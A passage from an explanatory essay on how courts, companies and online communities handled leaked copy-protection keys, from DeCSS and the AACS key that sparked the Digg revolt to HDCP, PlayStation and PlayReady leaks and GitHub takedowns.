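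The Norwegian evidence also weakens the California claim. Elfving had inferred that Johansen acquired the CSS secrets improperly, but the Borgarting Appellate Court found that a collaborator known as "the nomad" had reverse-engineered the Xing player. It found that Johansen had combined the nomad's code with another programmer's and added a user interface. Any breach of Xing's licence was therefore probably by the nomad.

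Johansen had tried to keep the source code secret. On 6 October 1999 he uploaded it by mistake and removed it the same day, fearing that the association would revoke the Xing key and disable DeCSS. The Oslo trial court noted that he also planned to ask people who had downloaded the code to delete it. But a programmer called Brian Demsky had already obtained a copy, and within three days he identified about 400 player keys and emailed them to Johansen. Someone else posted the source code anonymously on 25 October.

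### Whether a broken lock is still "effective"

Finnish courts had to decide whether an access control keeps its legal protection once tools for defeating it are common. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive protects "effective" technological measures, and its definition of "effective" refers to whether a measure "achieves the protection objective". In 2007 the Helsinki District Court acquitted defendants accused of helping others get past CSS. It held that CSS was no longer effective because free programs that defeated it were widely available. The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2008.

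The district court's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "effective", and CSS was weak. The Norwegian appeal judges found that its 40-bit keys gave only about 16 bits of real protection, or 65,536 possibilities. But the district court's reading would withdraw the law's protection when the technical protection can be broken, which is when owners need the law most. It would also create the incentive that worried Elfving, because people could make a circumvention tool lawful by distributing enough copies of it.

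This argument is weaker under the DMCA, because its definition depends on how a measure ordinarily works. Licensed players still needed CSS keys to open scrambled discs, no matter how many free programs could open them without keys.

### Why the New York order survived publication

Moreno explained the difference between the two American claims in his 2003 opinion. Under the DMCA, a court asks what a tool is primarily for, not whether the information in it is secret or how its maker obtained it. The association had not made a DMCA claim in California. Its trade secret claim required secrecy, which the hundreds of copies online had destroyed. The studios' DMCA claim in New York did not require secrecy, so the copies mattered there only to whether an injunction was worth granting, and Kaplan decided that it was.

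The two claims also involve different kinds of harm. Under trade secret law, another copy does the owner no further damage once everyone who wants the secret has it. Premo noted that the association had offered no evidence that further disclosure would cause more or different harm. The studios worried that people would use DeCSS to copy films, so each new user could add to their losses.

Trade secret law depends on secrecy, but it can restrict more kinds of speech than the trafficking ban, which applies only to circumvention tools and their parts. Elfving's order covered any information derived from the CSS keys and algorithms, on websites "or elsewhere", so it could have applied to a lecture or a printed page that would never decrypt a disc.

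## The HD DVD key that begins 09 F9

The DeCSS cases were mainly about a program, but a similar dispute arose in 2007 over a 128-bit number, one of the keys to the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts HD DVD and Blu-ray films. The number contained no instructions and was short enough to copy by hand.

Eight companies, including Sony, Toshiba, Microsoft and Disney, developed AACS, and a body called AACS LA licenses it. The designers had seen CSS broken, so they replaced its 40-bit cipher with a public standard with 128-bit keys and assumed from the start that secrets would leak from some players.

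### How AACS locks a disc

AACS puts several keys between the player and the film, and each one leads to the next. The specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), describes the chain in this order:

1. Every player contains a set of secret device keys, which its manufacturer gets from AACS LA.
2. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key.
3. Every disc carries a media key block, which holds the same media key encrypted several times, each time with a different processing key. A player that can calculate any one of those processing keys can recover the media key.
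4. The media key, together with an identifier for the particular film, unlocks the title keys, which decrypt the film itself.

The media key block makes revocation possible. AACS LA treats all possible players as the leaves of a tree, with a key at every leaf and fork. A player can calculate every key except those on the path from its own leaf to the top. AACS LA can therefore revoke a player by encrypting the media key with the key at that player's leaf, which every other player can calculate.

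Suppose there are only four players, with A and B on one branch and C and D on the other. To shut out C and D, AACS LA uses the key at the fork where those two meet. Shutting out A and C takes two encryptions, because the only fork above both is also above B and D. Each half of the tree therefore has its own additional set of keys. In the first half, only B can calculate the key at A's leaf, and in the second half, only D can calculate the key at C's.

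The real tree has room for about 2.1 billion players, compared with the 409 player keys of CSS. On average, AACS LA needs only 1.28 encryptions for each player it revokes. Once AACS LA changes the block on new discs, a revoked player can no longer open them.

When the first discs came out there were no players to revoke, but the method works only if it excludes at least one. The cryptographer Hal Finney explained the solution in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007). AACS LA reserved a leaf that belonged to no real player and encrypted the media key with the processing key at that leaf, which every real player could calculate. Strictly, AACS splits its tree into 512 smaller ones, each with its own reserved leaf, so there were 512 processing keys.

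Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who had testified for Corley, noticed that all the discs then on sale seemed to use the same 512 keys. Each player could calculate only one of them, but any one was enough to open any disc. In Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* (2007), a post on the blog he wrote with colleagues, he argued that AACS LA could easily have used different keys on different discs. One leaked key would then have opened fewer films, and each further leak would have helped AACS LA work out which player was compromised. Because the discs shared the same keys, the leaked key only narrowed the source to 1/512 of all possible players. One reader objected that AACS had a separate mechanism for tracing leaks, but Felten had not found it on any disc.

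Opening a film required suitable software and the film's identifier as well as the processing key. According to Finney, ordinary users could not easily read the identifier from the disc.

### From the first leaks to the April letters

On 26 December 2006 someone using the name muslix64 published a program that could unlock an HD DVD if the user supplied the keys for that film. Other people began collecting such keys, and by mid-January an unlocked copy of the film *Serenity* was on a file-sharing network. On 11 February 2007 arnezami, a member of the Doom9 web forum, posted the processing key that begins 09 F9, which worked for every film on sale. That month the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote the cipher textbook in Karn's case, said in *More AACS Cracking* (2007) that the designers had expected such leaks and that the interesting question was how well the system would recover.

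AACS LA could have revoked the leaking software players at once, but law-abiding customers would then have been unable to play new discs, so the makers first had to send them updated software with new keys. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out that new keys alone would have achieved little, because the attackers could have repeated their analysis. The makers also had to restructure the programs, which took longer. On 16 April, AACS LA announced in its *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (2007) that it was expiring the old keys, and told owners of the WinDVD and PowerDVD players to update them online.

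The next day its lawyers wrote to Google about four pages on Google's blogging service. The Harvard blog post *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key* (2007) reproduced the letter. The lawyers accused Google of offering the public a circumvention "component, or part thereof", and demanded that it remove the key and any direct links to it and confirm within a week that it had done so. One of the four web addresses contained the first 13 of the key's 16 bytes, so the lawyers had to print most of the key to demand its removal. An online archive of legal threats then published their letter.

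### The revolt on Digg

For two weeks few people noticed the letters. One letter concerned a class blog at the University of Southern California, where a student of the writer Cory Doctorow had posted the key to show how little information it took to defeat AACS. Doctorow removed the key, then linked from the website Boing Boing to a page called "Spread this number".

Digg was a news site whose users submitted links and voted them onto the front page. According to Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt*, someone submitted the "Spread this number" page on 30 April, and Digg removed it. A user submitted a copy, which received 15,492 votes, apparently a record. Digg removed that too and closed the user's account.

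At 1 pm Pacific time on 1 May, Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, explained that the company had to obey the law or risk a lawsuit that could shut it down. Users responded by submitting the key faster than the staff could delete it. For a while every item on the front page linked to it, and The Register's *Digg buried by users in piracy face-down* reported that the servers began to fail. About eight hours after Adelson's message, Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the company would stop deleting the number and wrote that if Digg lost, "at least we died trying." He put the number in the title of his post.

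Digg had 25 employees and about 16 million readers a month, according to *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a *New York Times* report reprinted in MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*. Adelson told the *Times* that the company was ignoring its lawyers' advice to stand by its users. Felten, however, suspected in Freedom to Tinker's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* that the company cared more about market share than principle, though he thought it remarkable that users could force its decision at all.

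Wikipedia's developers blocked the key with the site's spam filter because people were pasting it into unrelated articles. The site's publisher had received no letter. According to The Signpost's *Digg revolt over DVD key spills over to Wikipedia*, some editors objected that articles on HD DVD should at least mention the number, while others replied that they could describe the incident without it.

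### Counting the pages

Google's result counts rose steeply that week, but the reported figures conflict. A student project at Stanford University (2007) gives 9,410 results at the start and more than 700,000 within a week. On 2 May, Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) found 57,200 pages and noted that Boing Boing had reported 32,000 earlier that day, but a different search that morning had returned nearly 300,000. By Friday 4 May the BBC put the total at almost 700,000, while Boing Boing's post about the BBC report, *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007), gave more than 802,000.

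Google estimates these totals, and an estimate can change with the spacing and punctuation of the search. The totals are for pages, though Boing Boing called them websites, and a single busy forum could account for hundreds of pages. Some people were also adding the key to unrelated videos and auction listings to attract attention. In Touretzky's 2001 search, Google judged fewer than half of the results to be distinct. The totals show that the key spread very quickly in the first week of May, but they don't measure how many people published it.

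### Whether a number can be a component

Many people who posted the key thought AACS LA was claiming to own a number. Felten encouraged this view. *Framing the DMCA* (Patrick, 2007) quotes him asking why anyone should be able to pick a number at random and declare ownership of it. A few days later, in *You Can Own an Integer Too* (Felten, 2007), he offered every visitor to his website a random number of their own. The site used the number to encrypt a copyrighted haiku, which made the number a device for accessing the haiku without permission.

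As the joke implies, section 1201 can apply to any number, depending on what the number unlocks. But this is far from ownership, because the trafficking ban covers only supplying the number as a circumvention tool or part of one. People can still use the same digits for other purposes. For example, the Linux kernel contained the AACS key, split into two halves, from 2007 until 2024. A programmer had chosen the halves as arbitrary markers for detecting memory errors, and the kernel didn't use them to decrypt films.

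Lawyers and programmers disagreed about whether the bare key was a "component". Perry Metzger, writing on the same mailing list as Finney, argued in *can a random number be subject to a takedown?* (2007) that a circumvention tool had to be something like a program or a device. He thought the key was no more a tool than an explanation of how to attack AACS would be. *AACS vows to fight bloggers over number*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, instead called the key a very important element of a circumvention device. Chris Sprigman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the *New York Times* that spreading even parts of a circumvention technique was illegal.

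Metzger's definition fits a complete tool, but Congress also banned parts of tools, and decryption software is useless without a key, which DeCSS contained. A better objection is that the statute covers what is "primarily designed or produced" for circumvention, while the key was originally made to let licensed players open discs lawfully. EFF expected AACS LA to argue that whoever extracted the key had produced it for circumvention. A court might not have needed to accept that argument, because the statute also bans anything that has little commercial use apart from circumvention. In the 321 Studios case, Judge Illston had also decided that the company's use of genuine CSS keys did not help its case, because it had no permission to use them.

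AACS LA would probably have had a good case against someone who posted the key next to instructions for copying films. A case against Keith Burgon would have been harder to win. Burgon, a 24-year-old musician, sang the digits to guitar accompaniment in a video played more than 45,000 times. Kaplan had held that Corley's reasons for posting DeCSS did not matter. A court that applied this rule strictly would have had to treat the song as a component of decryption software, because a listener could write down the digits.

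### Whether the number was speech

Michael Ayers, the chairman of AACS LA's business group, accepted that people had a right to criticise copy protection. But he told the BBC that anyone who distributed keys was outside "the realm of protected free speech" (Smalley, 2007, *AACS group will fight bloggers*). Doctorow disagreed. He wrote that seeing how little information it took to undo AACS was critical to his students' understanding of how fragile the system was.

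Felten made much the same point without printing the key, so the number was not essential to the debate. But printing it proved that the secret was out, and after Digg's removals it also had a political meaning. Protesters put the number on T-shirts. John Marcotte, a website editor, designed a flag whose five coloured stripes encoded most of the key's sixteen bytes, since computers store a colour as three bytes. Few of the people who displayed the flag or wore the shirts could have used the key to copy a film.

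The key conveys information to people, so it would count as speech under Newman's reasoning in Corley's case. Newman allowed Congress to restrict DeCSS because of what it could make a computer do. A key alone cannot make a computer do anything, which would be a reason to protect it more strongly than DeCSS. However, Newman also compared DeCSS to the combination of a safe, and the AACS key resembles a combination more closely than DeCSS does.

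Under intermediate scrutiny, AACS LA would also have had to explain why it needed to suppress the number when it could revoke the compromised players. It could fairly have answered that revocation did not protect discs already sold, and that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive one available. But it might have had more trouble proving harm, since unlocked copies of the films on those discs were already online.

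David Kairys, a constitutional law professor at Temple University, thought Digg's users had a weak free speech claim, but in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007) he warned AACS LA that it could weaken its position by pursuing people who were not harming it. AACS LA never sued Digg, no court decided the question, and nobody faced charges for finding or publishing the key.

### The risk to hosts

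Digg faced more legal risk than its users did. Kaplan had held that the section 512 safe harbour does not cover trafficking claims, and Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, warned that a host might owe damages even if it removed every post as soon as someone complained. If a court had treated 500 posts as separate offers, damages of $200 to $2,500 each would have totalled $100,000 to $1.25 million.

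Another law, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields websites from many claims over what their users post. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggested that it might have protected Digg, but still called leaving the key up risky. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law, so a court would have had to decide whether that exception covers section 1201.

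Google later handled section 1201 complaints separately from ordinary copyright notices. TorrentFreak's *Fake ‘U.S. Copyright Office’ Sends Takedown Notices to Google* described a batch of section 1201 complaints whose sender falsely used the name of the US Copyright Office, which is not supposed to take sides in such disputes.

### Why the letters backfired

The letters caused no uproar for two weeks. The revolt began when Digg deleted a popular post and closed a user's account. One reader of Felten's blog recalled that people were angrier about Digg deleting discussions of the censorship than about the key. Von Lohmann called the episode a perfect example of how a lawyer can turn a little story into a huge one, but that explanation leaves out Digg's role.

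Drawing on other cases, Sue Curry Jansen and Brian Martin argued in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015) that censorship provokes outrage when many people learn of it and consider it unjust, so censors do better when they can hide it. This may explain why publicity mattered here. In April only the recipients and a few specialists knew about the letters, but Digg announced its removals to millions of readers.

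William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), studied the effects of China's abrupt block of Instagram in 2014. Many users obtained software to get around the block, then used it to reach other sites the government had banned long before. Hobbs and Roberts concluded that people have a strong reason to resist when a censor suddenly takes away something they already use. Digg's users were similarly accustomed to choosing the front page themselves, and they could resist by copying and pasting a line of text, without special software. The comparison is limited, though, because they faced a small company that needed their visits, not a government.

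Famous cases are a biased sample, because a removal that works doesn't make the news and people who study backfires can easily overlook it. The Stanford project says most websites complied with AACS LA's first letters. A site that collected film keys withdrew a tool for looking them up automatically after a DMCA complaint, and no revolt followed. Ayers said many of the sites his group contacted had cooperated. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even Doctorow, one of AACS LA's most outspoken critics, had taken the key down. Estimates of how many letters AACS LA sent range from dozens to hundreds. Without a record of how each recipient responded, nobody can calculate how often the letters worked.

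Removing most copies of the key would have achieved little, because anyone could post it again. In Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*, Felten compared the sixteen-byte key with the films it unlocked, each more than a gigabyte. He argued that if the industry could not stop people sharing files that large, it had no hope of stopping them sharing the key.

Ayers gave the *Los Angeles Times* writer Jon Healey two reasons for the letters (*AACS Diggs a hole*, Healey 2007). AACS LA wanted to limit copying until it could disable the old players, and to show that it would not stand by while people attacked its system. The first reason made some sense in April, when the key was still fairly obscure and films protected by it were going on sale. But the letters made the key famous about three weeks before the first discs it could not open came out. Finney suspected that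 AACS LA was really trying to discourage people from publishing the next key.

### What revocation achieved

The first discs with a new media key block, including *The Matrix Trilogy*, were due in shops on 22 May. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that customers who received copies early had confirmed that the leaked keys did not decrypt them. In that sense revocation worked as its designers intended, and it did not require removing the number from any website. The leaked keys still worked on films already on sale, because AACS LA could not change discs that customers had at home.

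On 17 May, five days before the new discs were released, SlySoft, a company based in Antigua, updated its AnyDVD program to copy them. The company had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA revoked the others. The update did not reveal a key to the public, but on 23 May an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in the comments on Felten's blog. About a week later, arnezami confirmed that it worked.

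One of Felten's readers explained how AACS LA could find out which player SlySoft had used. It could press a test disc that only half of the suspected players' keys would open, see whether AnyDVD could copy it, and repeat the test on the half that included the player. Ten discs would be enough to identify one player among 1,024. But AACS LA's licence required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, and SlySoft could keep several more keys in reserve.

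The value of revocation therefore depends on how quickly attackers find the next key. Suppose AACS LA changes the media key block every 17 weeks and attackers need three weeks to break each version. Films released at the start would be secure for three weeks, and films released in the last 14 weeks could be decrypted from the day they went on sale. AACS LA had originally planned to update keys only every 18 months, according to CDRinfo.

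Attackers defeated the version released in April 2008 within five days. For one that appeared around September 2008, hobbyists did not publish a processing key until the following March, although commercial programs may have opened the discs sooner. Although 09 F9 had worked on the first discs, revocation meant that no single published key would work on every future disc. It did not stop copying, but people who wanted to copy new films increasingly relied on a supplier that kept finding keys. Freedom to Tinker observed that circumvention had "gone commercial", with SlySoft in the lead.

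### Suing the sellers

AACS LA had more success in court against these suppliers than it could have expected against Digg's users. In 2014 it sued the Chinese maker of DVDFab, another copying program, in New York. In March, Judge Vernon Broderick granted a preliminary injunction that barred the company from selling its AACS circumvention software in the United States. The order also applied to companies that DVDFab relied on, including those that ran its web addresses and processed its payments. DVDFab moved to new addresses, and AACS LA had to return to court in 2015 to extend the order.

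SlySoft was based in Antigua, which made it harder to pursue from the United States. AACS LA complained to the Antiguan authorities, and in 2014 a court there convicted the company's owner, Giancarlo Bettini, on six charges and fined him $30,000. SlySoft closed in February 2016. Within weeks, some of its developers released a new version of AnyDVD under the name RedFox.

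## Leaked keys that could not easily be replaced

AACS LA could stop a leaked key from opening new discs by changing the media key block it put on them. A company that has built the same key into millions of products cannot easily replace it. Between 2009 and 2011, keys for Texas Instruments calculators, Intel's video-cable encryption and Sony's PlayStation 3 became public. Texas Instruments sent letters to bloggers, Intel threatened makers of unlicensed hardware, and Sony sued the man who had published its key.

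### Texas Instruments' calculators

Texas Instruments (TI) designed its graphing calculators to load an operating system only if it carried the company's signature. But its signing keys were only 512 bits long, and in 2009 hobbyists pooled their computers and calculated most of the keys within weeks. In *Texas Instruments Signing Keys Broken*, Schneier (2009) listed operating-system keys for models from the TI-73 to the Voyage 200 and concluded that even an obscure product with no obvious financial value to attackers needs keys of adequate length.

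The hobbyists wanted to write their own operating systems. Brandon Wilson, a 25-year-old programmer in Tennessee, posted the key for the TI-83 Plus in August, and TI soon sent a letter demanding that he remove it. TI claimed that the calculator "uses encryption to effectively control access to the operating system code", according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Texas Instruments, Calculator Hackers Don't Add Up* (2009). TI also wrote to Smith, a student at the University of Washington who had posted key material, and to Tom Cross, a security researcher who had only linked to a forum discussion of the keys. All three complied. The Register's *Texas Instruments aims lawyers at calculator hackers* (2009) noted that neither Wilson nor Smith had asked a lawyer first.

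EFF took up the hobbyists' case and replied to TI on 13 October. It argued that the signature check did not control access to TI's operating system, because TI offered the software unencrypted for download on its website. EFF relied on a case about printer cartridges, in which the judges said that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock. It also argued that running your own software on your own calculator has nothing to do with copyright infringement, and that the DMCA's exception for reverse engineering covered the hobbyists anyway.

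EFF's argument about access was the strongest. A signature check controls which software a calculator will run, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying TI's own code. The AACS key, by contrast, decrypted films that people could not otherwise watch. EFF's other arguments were less certain because courts disagreed about whether section 1201 requires a connection to infringement, and Kaplan's narrow reading of the reverse engineering exception could have excluded bloggers who only repeated the keys.

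According to HITB's *TI calculator hackers didn't violate DMCA*, EFF said its clients would restore their posts on 26 October unless TI produced evidence of a violation. TI did not reply, and the posts went back up. But TI kept sending demands to other people, and wrote to Smith's university about a second page with the same keys. Smith responded with a counter-notice under section 512, although TI's complaint was about circumvention. Wikipedia's publisher had also removed the keys from an article on 7 October, and an editor sent it a counter-notice two years later.

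TI knew who the bloggers were and could easily have sued them in the United States. But it had little to gain from a test case it might lose, while the letters cost almost nothing and had worked on all three people before EFF intervened. Michael (2009), in *TI DMCA Situation Update*, a post on the calculator site ticalc.org, would have preferred TI to sue and lose because that would have set a precedent. The keys had appeared on WikiLeaks after the takedown demands, according to Cemetech's *TI, the DMCA, and the Calculator Programming Community*, so removing them from the blogs would not have made them secret again.

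Readers of ticalc.org debated whether TI could switch to new keys. One explained that TI could sign future operating systems with a different key, update some older models to recognise it, and build new calculators to reject the old key. Wilson thought that the update would fail on many calculators and that hobbyists would crack any replacement key within a week. He was probably right about another 512-bit key, but other readers pointed out that a 1,024-bit key would be far too hard for hobbyists to crack. TI could therefore fix the problem in new calculators, but it could not force existing owners to install an update that only took away their choice of software.

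Another reader suggested that TI sent the letters to satisfy schools and exam boards, which disliked unofficial operating systems and wanted TI to act. That was speculation, but it would explain why TI kept sending demands after the keys were on WikiLeaks and it had let EFF's deadline pass.

### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels by cable from a player or set-top box to a television. Intel developed HDCP and oversees its licensing. In September 2010 someone posted a set of numbers on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and other sites copied them. Within days Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop told Fox News that the numbers appeared to be the HDCP master key.

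The master key is a secret grid of numbers from which the licensing body calculates the private numbers inside every HDCP device. Suppose the grid has only two rows, with 3 and 5 in the first and 5 and 2 in the second:

- The licensing body assigns a television the first row, so the television's private numbers are 3 and 5.
- It assigns a player both rows, so the player's private numbers are the column totals, 8 and 7.
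- When someone connects them, each device tells the other which rows it has, but not its private numbers.
- The television adds its first and second numbers, because the player has both rows, and gets 8.
- The player uses only its first number, because the television has only the first row, and also gets 8.

The two devices now share a secret that they have not sent along the cable, and they use it to encrypt the video. The real grid is 40 by 40, and its numbers are much larger. Anyone who has the grid can calculate any device's private numbers from the row list that the device openly announces, just as the licensing body does.

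The leak of the master key defeated both purposes of HDCP, as Felten explained in comments quoted in Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. An eavesdropper could work out the secret that two devices shared and decrypt the video, and a manufacturer without a licence could produce keys that genuine televisions and players would accept. Revoking keys could not fix this, because a blacklist excludes only the devices on it, and anyone with the master key can calculate keys for a device that is not listed. Intel could not issue a new master key either, because new players would not have worked with televisions that people already owned.

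Scott Crosby and colleagues had shown years earlier that someone who collected the keys of a modest number of devices could reconstruct the master key. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* concluded that someone had apparently done this. If so, Intel could not have prevented the leak through its own secrecy, because the master key's security depended on every licensee protecting the keys in its products.

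Intel directed its legal threats at hardware makers. Waldrop said using the key would in practice mean building a box or making a chip, and "there are definitely enforcement actions" against anyone who used it to make a circumvention device. He told Cablefax that enforcement was a big part of Intel's strategy because technical measures would never solve every problem.

Companies that sold unlicensed devices were a more promising legal target than websites. Publishing the grid cost nothing, but a device company needed a factory, distributors and customers, and a court could order it to stop selling. Several hundred companies already held licences (TechPowerUp, 2010), and an established television maker had good reason to keep its licence rather than risk a lawsuit. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a report that the most likely threat was disreputable hardware makers, perhaps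 in China, who would be harder to sue. American courts could still act against their products when they reached American shops.

The strategy depended on the key being hard to use without special equipment. One of Schneier's readers objected that software could do the same calculations, given enough processing power. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer interviewed by Cablefax, thought capturing and recompressing so much video would take significant engineering, but he expected someone to build a suitable device eventually. At the end of 2015, Intel's licensing subsidiary and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese manufacturer, over boxes that they said removed or weakened HDCP protection.

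Princeton CITP expected little change for consumers, because HDCP had always been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". On that view, Intel could still keep most of what it wanted after losing the secret, as long as the big manufacturers went on taking licences. HDCP 2.0, which had better encryption, offered a longer-term technical remedy, but it could not protect video sent to older televisions that supported only the previous version.

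### The PlayStation 3 key

Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3) ran only software that Sony had signed. At the end of 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that a mistake in how Sony produced its signatures had exposed its signing keys. George Hotz, who was already known for unlocking the iPhone, then published a PS3 key on his website, which let other people sign software for the console.

Sony sued in California in January 2011. The defendants were Hotz, Hector Martin Cantero, Sven Peter and fail0verflow, according to IBTimes' *Sony wins temporary injunction against PlayStation hacker Hotz*. Sony claimed they had together spread a procedure that would let PS3 owners run pirated games. It sued under the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and added claims such as breach of contract and trespass. Hotz denied the allegations.

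Sony had a stronger DMCA claim than TI. TI gave away its calculator's operating system, so nobody needed to pirate it, but games were Sony's main business and the signature check helped stop unauthorised copies from running. Sony could therefore point to a link with copyright infringement, even if Hotz and many others wanted only to run their own programs.

The case went to Judge Illston, who seven years earlier had stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD copying software. On 27 January she granted a temporary restraining order that barred Hotz from posting or distributing ways to get past the PS3's protection. The order, as quoted in tekgoblin's *Sony Wins Restraining Order Against Geohot*, also forbade him to "provide links from any website to any other website" offering such material. Hotz had ten business days to hand over his computers and hard drives.

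Hotz's lawyer argued that an order could not prevent further injury because the keys were already all over the internet. "That cat is not going back in the bag," he said, according to GameSpot's *Sony gets impound order for PS3 hacker's computers*. Illston nevertheless signed Sony's draft with few changes and agreed that it was necessary to prevent "immediate and irreparable injury". The lawyer was right that the order could not make the keys secret again, but it also covered any tools Hotz might release next, and he was one of the few people skilled enough to produce them.

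It was less clear whether a California court had jurisdiction over Hotz. Sony argued that he had accepted the PlayStation Network's terms, which required users to sue and be sued in California, but he said he had never agreed to them. He had done the work in New Jersey, though BTLJ, the website of a Berkeley law journal, pointed out that he had used Twitter, YouTube and PayPal, all based in California. After a hearing on 10 February, Illston turned the restraining order into a preliminary injunction, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. In March a magistrate judge let Sony demand records of visitors to Hotz's website, partly to find out how many came from California.

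That February, a Sony marketing account on Twitter repeated the secret that the company's lawyers were trying to suppress. The account was in the name of Kevin Butler, a fictional vice-president from Sony's advertisements. A user sent it a taunt containing a string of letters and digits that news reports identified as the PS3 key. The account reposted the whole string with a joke about the board game Battleship, apparently without anyone recognising it, and later deleted the post. The code was already easy to find, so the post did Sony little practical harm, but it showed how hard it is to contain a secret that even the owner's staff might mistake for meaningless text.

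Sony and Hotz announced a settlement in April. He admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent injunction against getting past the protection on any Sony product or helping others to do so. Each violation would cost him $10,000, up to a total of $250,000. Because the case settled, no court made a final ruling on whether California had jurisdiction, whether a signing key is a circumvention "component", or whether the First Amendment protected its publication. The settlement did not bind the many other people who had copied the key, which remained available.

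Sony issued updates that made consoles reject new software signed with the leaked key, and it required current software for online play. Owners who never installed the updates could still use the key. In February Sony also threatened to permanently ban from its network any console running unauthorised software, which it could do without a court order or the owner's name.

### The reported PlayStation 5 boot keys

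On 31 December 2025, someone published what appeared to be keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM, the code that runs first when the console starts. This code is built into the processor, so Sony cannot change it on consoles it has already sold. According to TechSpot, a post on X about the keys soon disappeared, but by then copies were on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers and on the message board 4chan.

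The reports mostly go back to one website, The CyberSec Guru, and a second well-known console hacker who supported the claim. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and noted that Sony had not commented. The reports differ on what the keys do. TechSpot and IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* said they are used to check whether the next piece of software is genuine, while Tom's Hardware said hackers could use them to decrypt and study that software.

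Under either description, the leak did not include Sony's signing key. A key that only checks signatures cannot produce them, and someone who can read Sony's boot software must still find a flaw in it before the console will run other software. The leak may make such flaws easier to find, but several headlines and predictions of a new age of piracy went beyond the evidence.

Sony could hardly pursue everyone who had the keys, since many of them used pseudonyms. It could put different keys in new chips, but Tom's Hardware thought a recall of existing consoles was unlikely because of the cost. For consoles already sold, Sony's best option was to fix flaws in the software that loads later.

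By October 2026, PlayStation 5 owners were using a jailbreak, a way of running software that Sony had not approved. It exploited ordinary software flaws, which Sony fixed in version 14.10 of the console's system software, according to *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* (Frank, 2026). Sony then required that version for access to its online network, so owners could not both keep the jailbreak and play online. At about the same time, an unofficial software store called Overdrive disappeared after attracting millions of views, but *PS5 Homebrew Store Vanishes as Replacement Repositories Emerge Amid Sony Backlash* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that replacements quickly appeared. Sony did not need to find or close those sites to enforce the update requirement.

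### PlayReady certificates and removal requests to GitHub

Streaming services have more control than console makers because they can refuse to send a film. Many of them, including Netflix and Disney+, use Microsoft's PlayReady to encrypt video. A device uses a certificate and its secret keys to prove that it is an approved player. SL2000 certificates cover software protection, while SL3000 certificates add hardware protection and are meant for the highest-quality video.

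In 2025 an anonymous GitHub account published a list of SL2000 and SL3000 certificates. Red Hot Cyber reported that nobody knew where they had come from. Microsoft asked GitHub, which it owns, to remove the SL3000 certificates, and GitHub deleted them along with two forks (copies of the project under other users' accounts). The SL2000 certificates stayed online, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*. Microsoft did not explain why it left them out of its request, but the SL3000 certificates threatened more valuable films.

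Amazon indefinitely suspended Prime Video accounts that had used leaked certificates, citing terms of use that forbid circumvention. A streaming service can do this because users have to log in and request each film, whereas AACS LA could not see what people did with discs at home. Microsoft can also revoke a PlayReady certificate so that services stop accepting it, but genuine devices with the same certificate may then stop working too, a problem AACS LA had also faced.

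Microsoft has used different legal grounds for its takedown requests. In 2014 it asked GitHub to remove a program that unlocked its Xbox music service. Its lawyers wrote in *Code Enabling Unlawful Circumvention of Xbox Music DRM* (2014) that the request was not a copyright notice under section 512, because Microsoft did not own the music. Ten years later it used GitHub's copyright form for a request over SL2000 certificates. Microsoft (2024) described the certificates as part of its own PlayReady product and answered "No" when the form asked whether it had technological measures controlling access to its copyrighted content.

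Microsoft's answer probably reflects the same problem as in 2014, though it looks odd from a company that sells access controls. PlayReady protects other companies' films, but the form asked about Microsoft's own work. It is doubtful that anyone can own copyright in a machine-generated secret number. GitHub did not have to settle that question, because it removed the files under its own rule against sharing unauthorised product licensing keys.

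GitHub gives developers more chance to respond in some other cases. At the end of 2021 the MPA, the film industry's trade body, asked it to remove programs that exploited Widevine, Google's rival to PlayReady. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted the projects' owners, let them make changes and offered to connect them with legal help, according to a note published with the request (MPA, 2021). By then the leak had already spread. TorrentFreak (2022) found that hundreds of forks had appeared within days, and that the original account had vanished, possibly because its owner had planned to withdraw the code.

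Google had similar trouble with a Widevine key in 2020. It asked GitHub to remove the key, but TorrentFreak could still find it easily through Google Search.

TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that GitHub received 645 circumvention claims in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. GitHub removed 47,228 projects that year in response to DMCA claims of all kinds. These figures show that companies still rely heavily on removal requests, but they don't show how many of the removed files people could find elsewhere.

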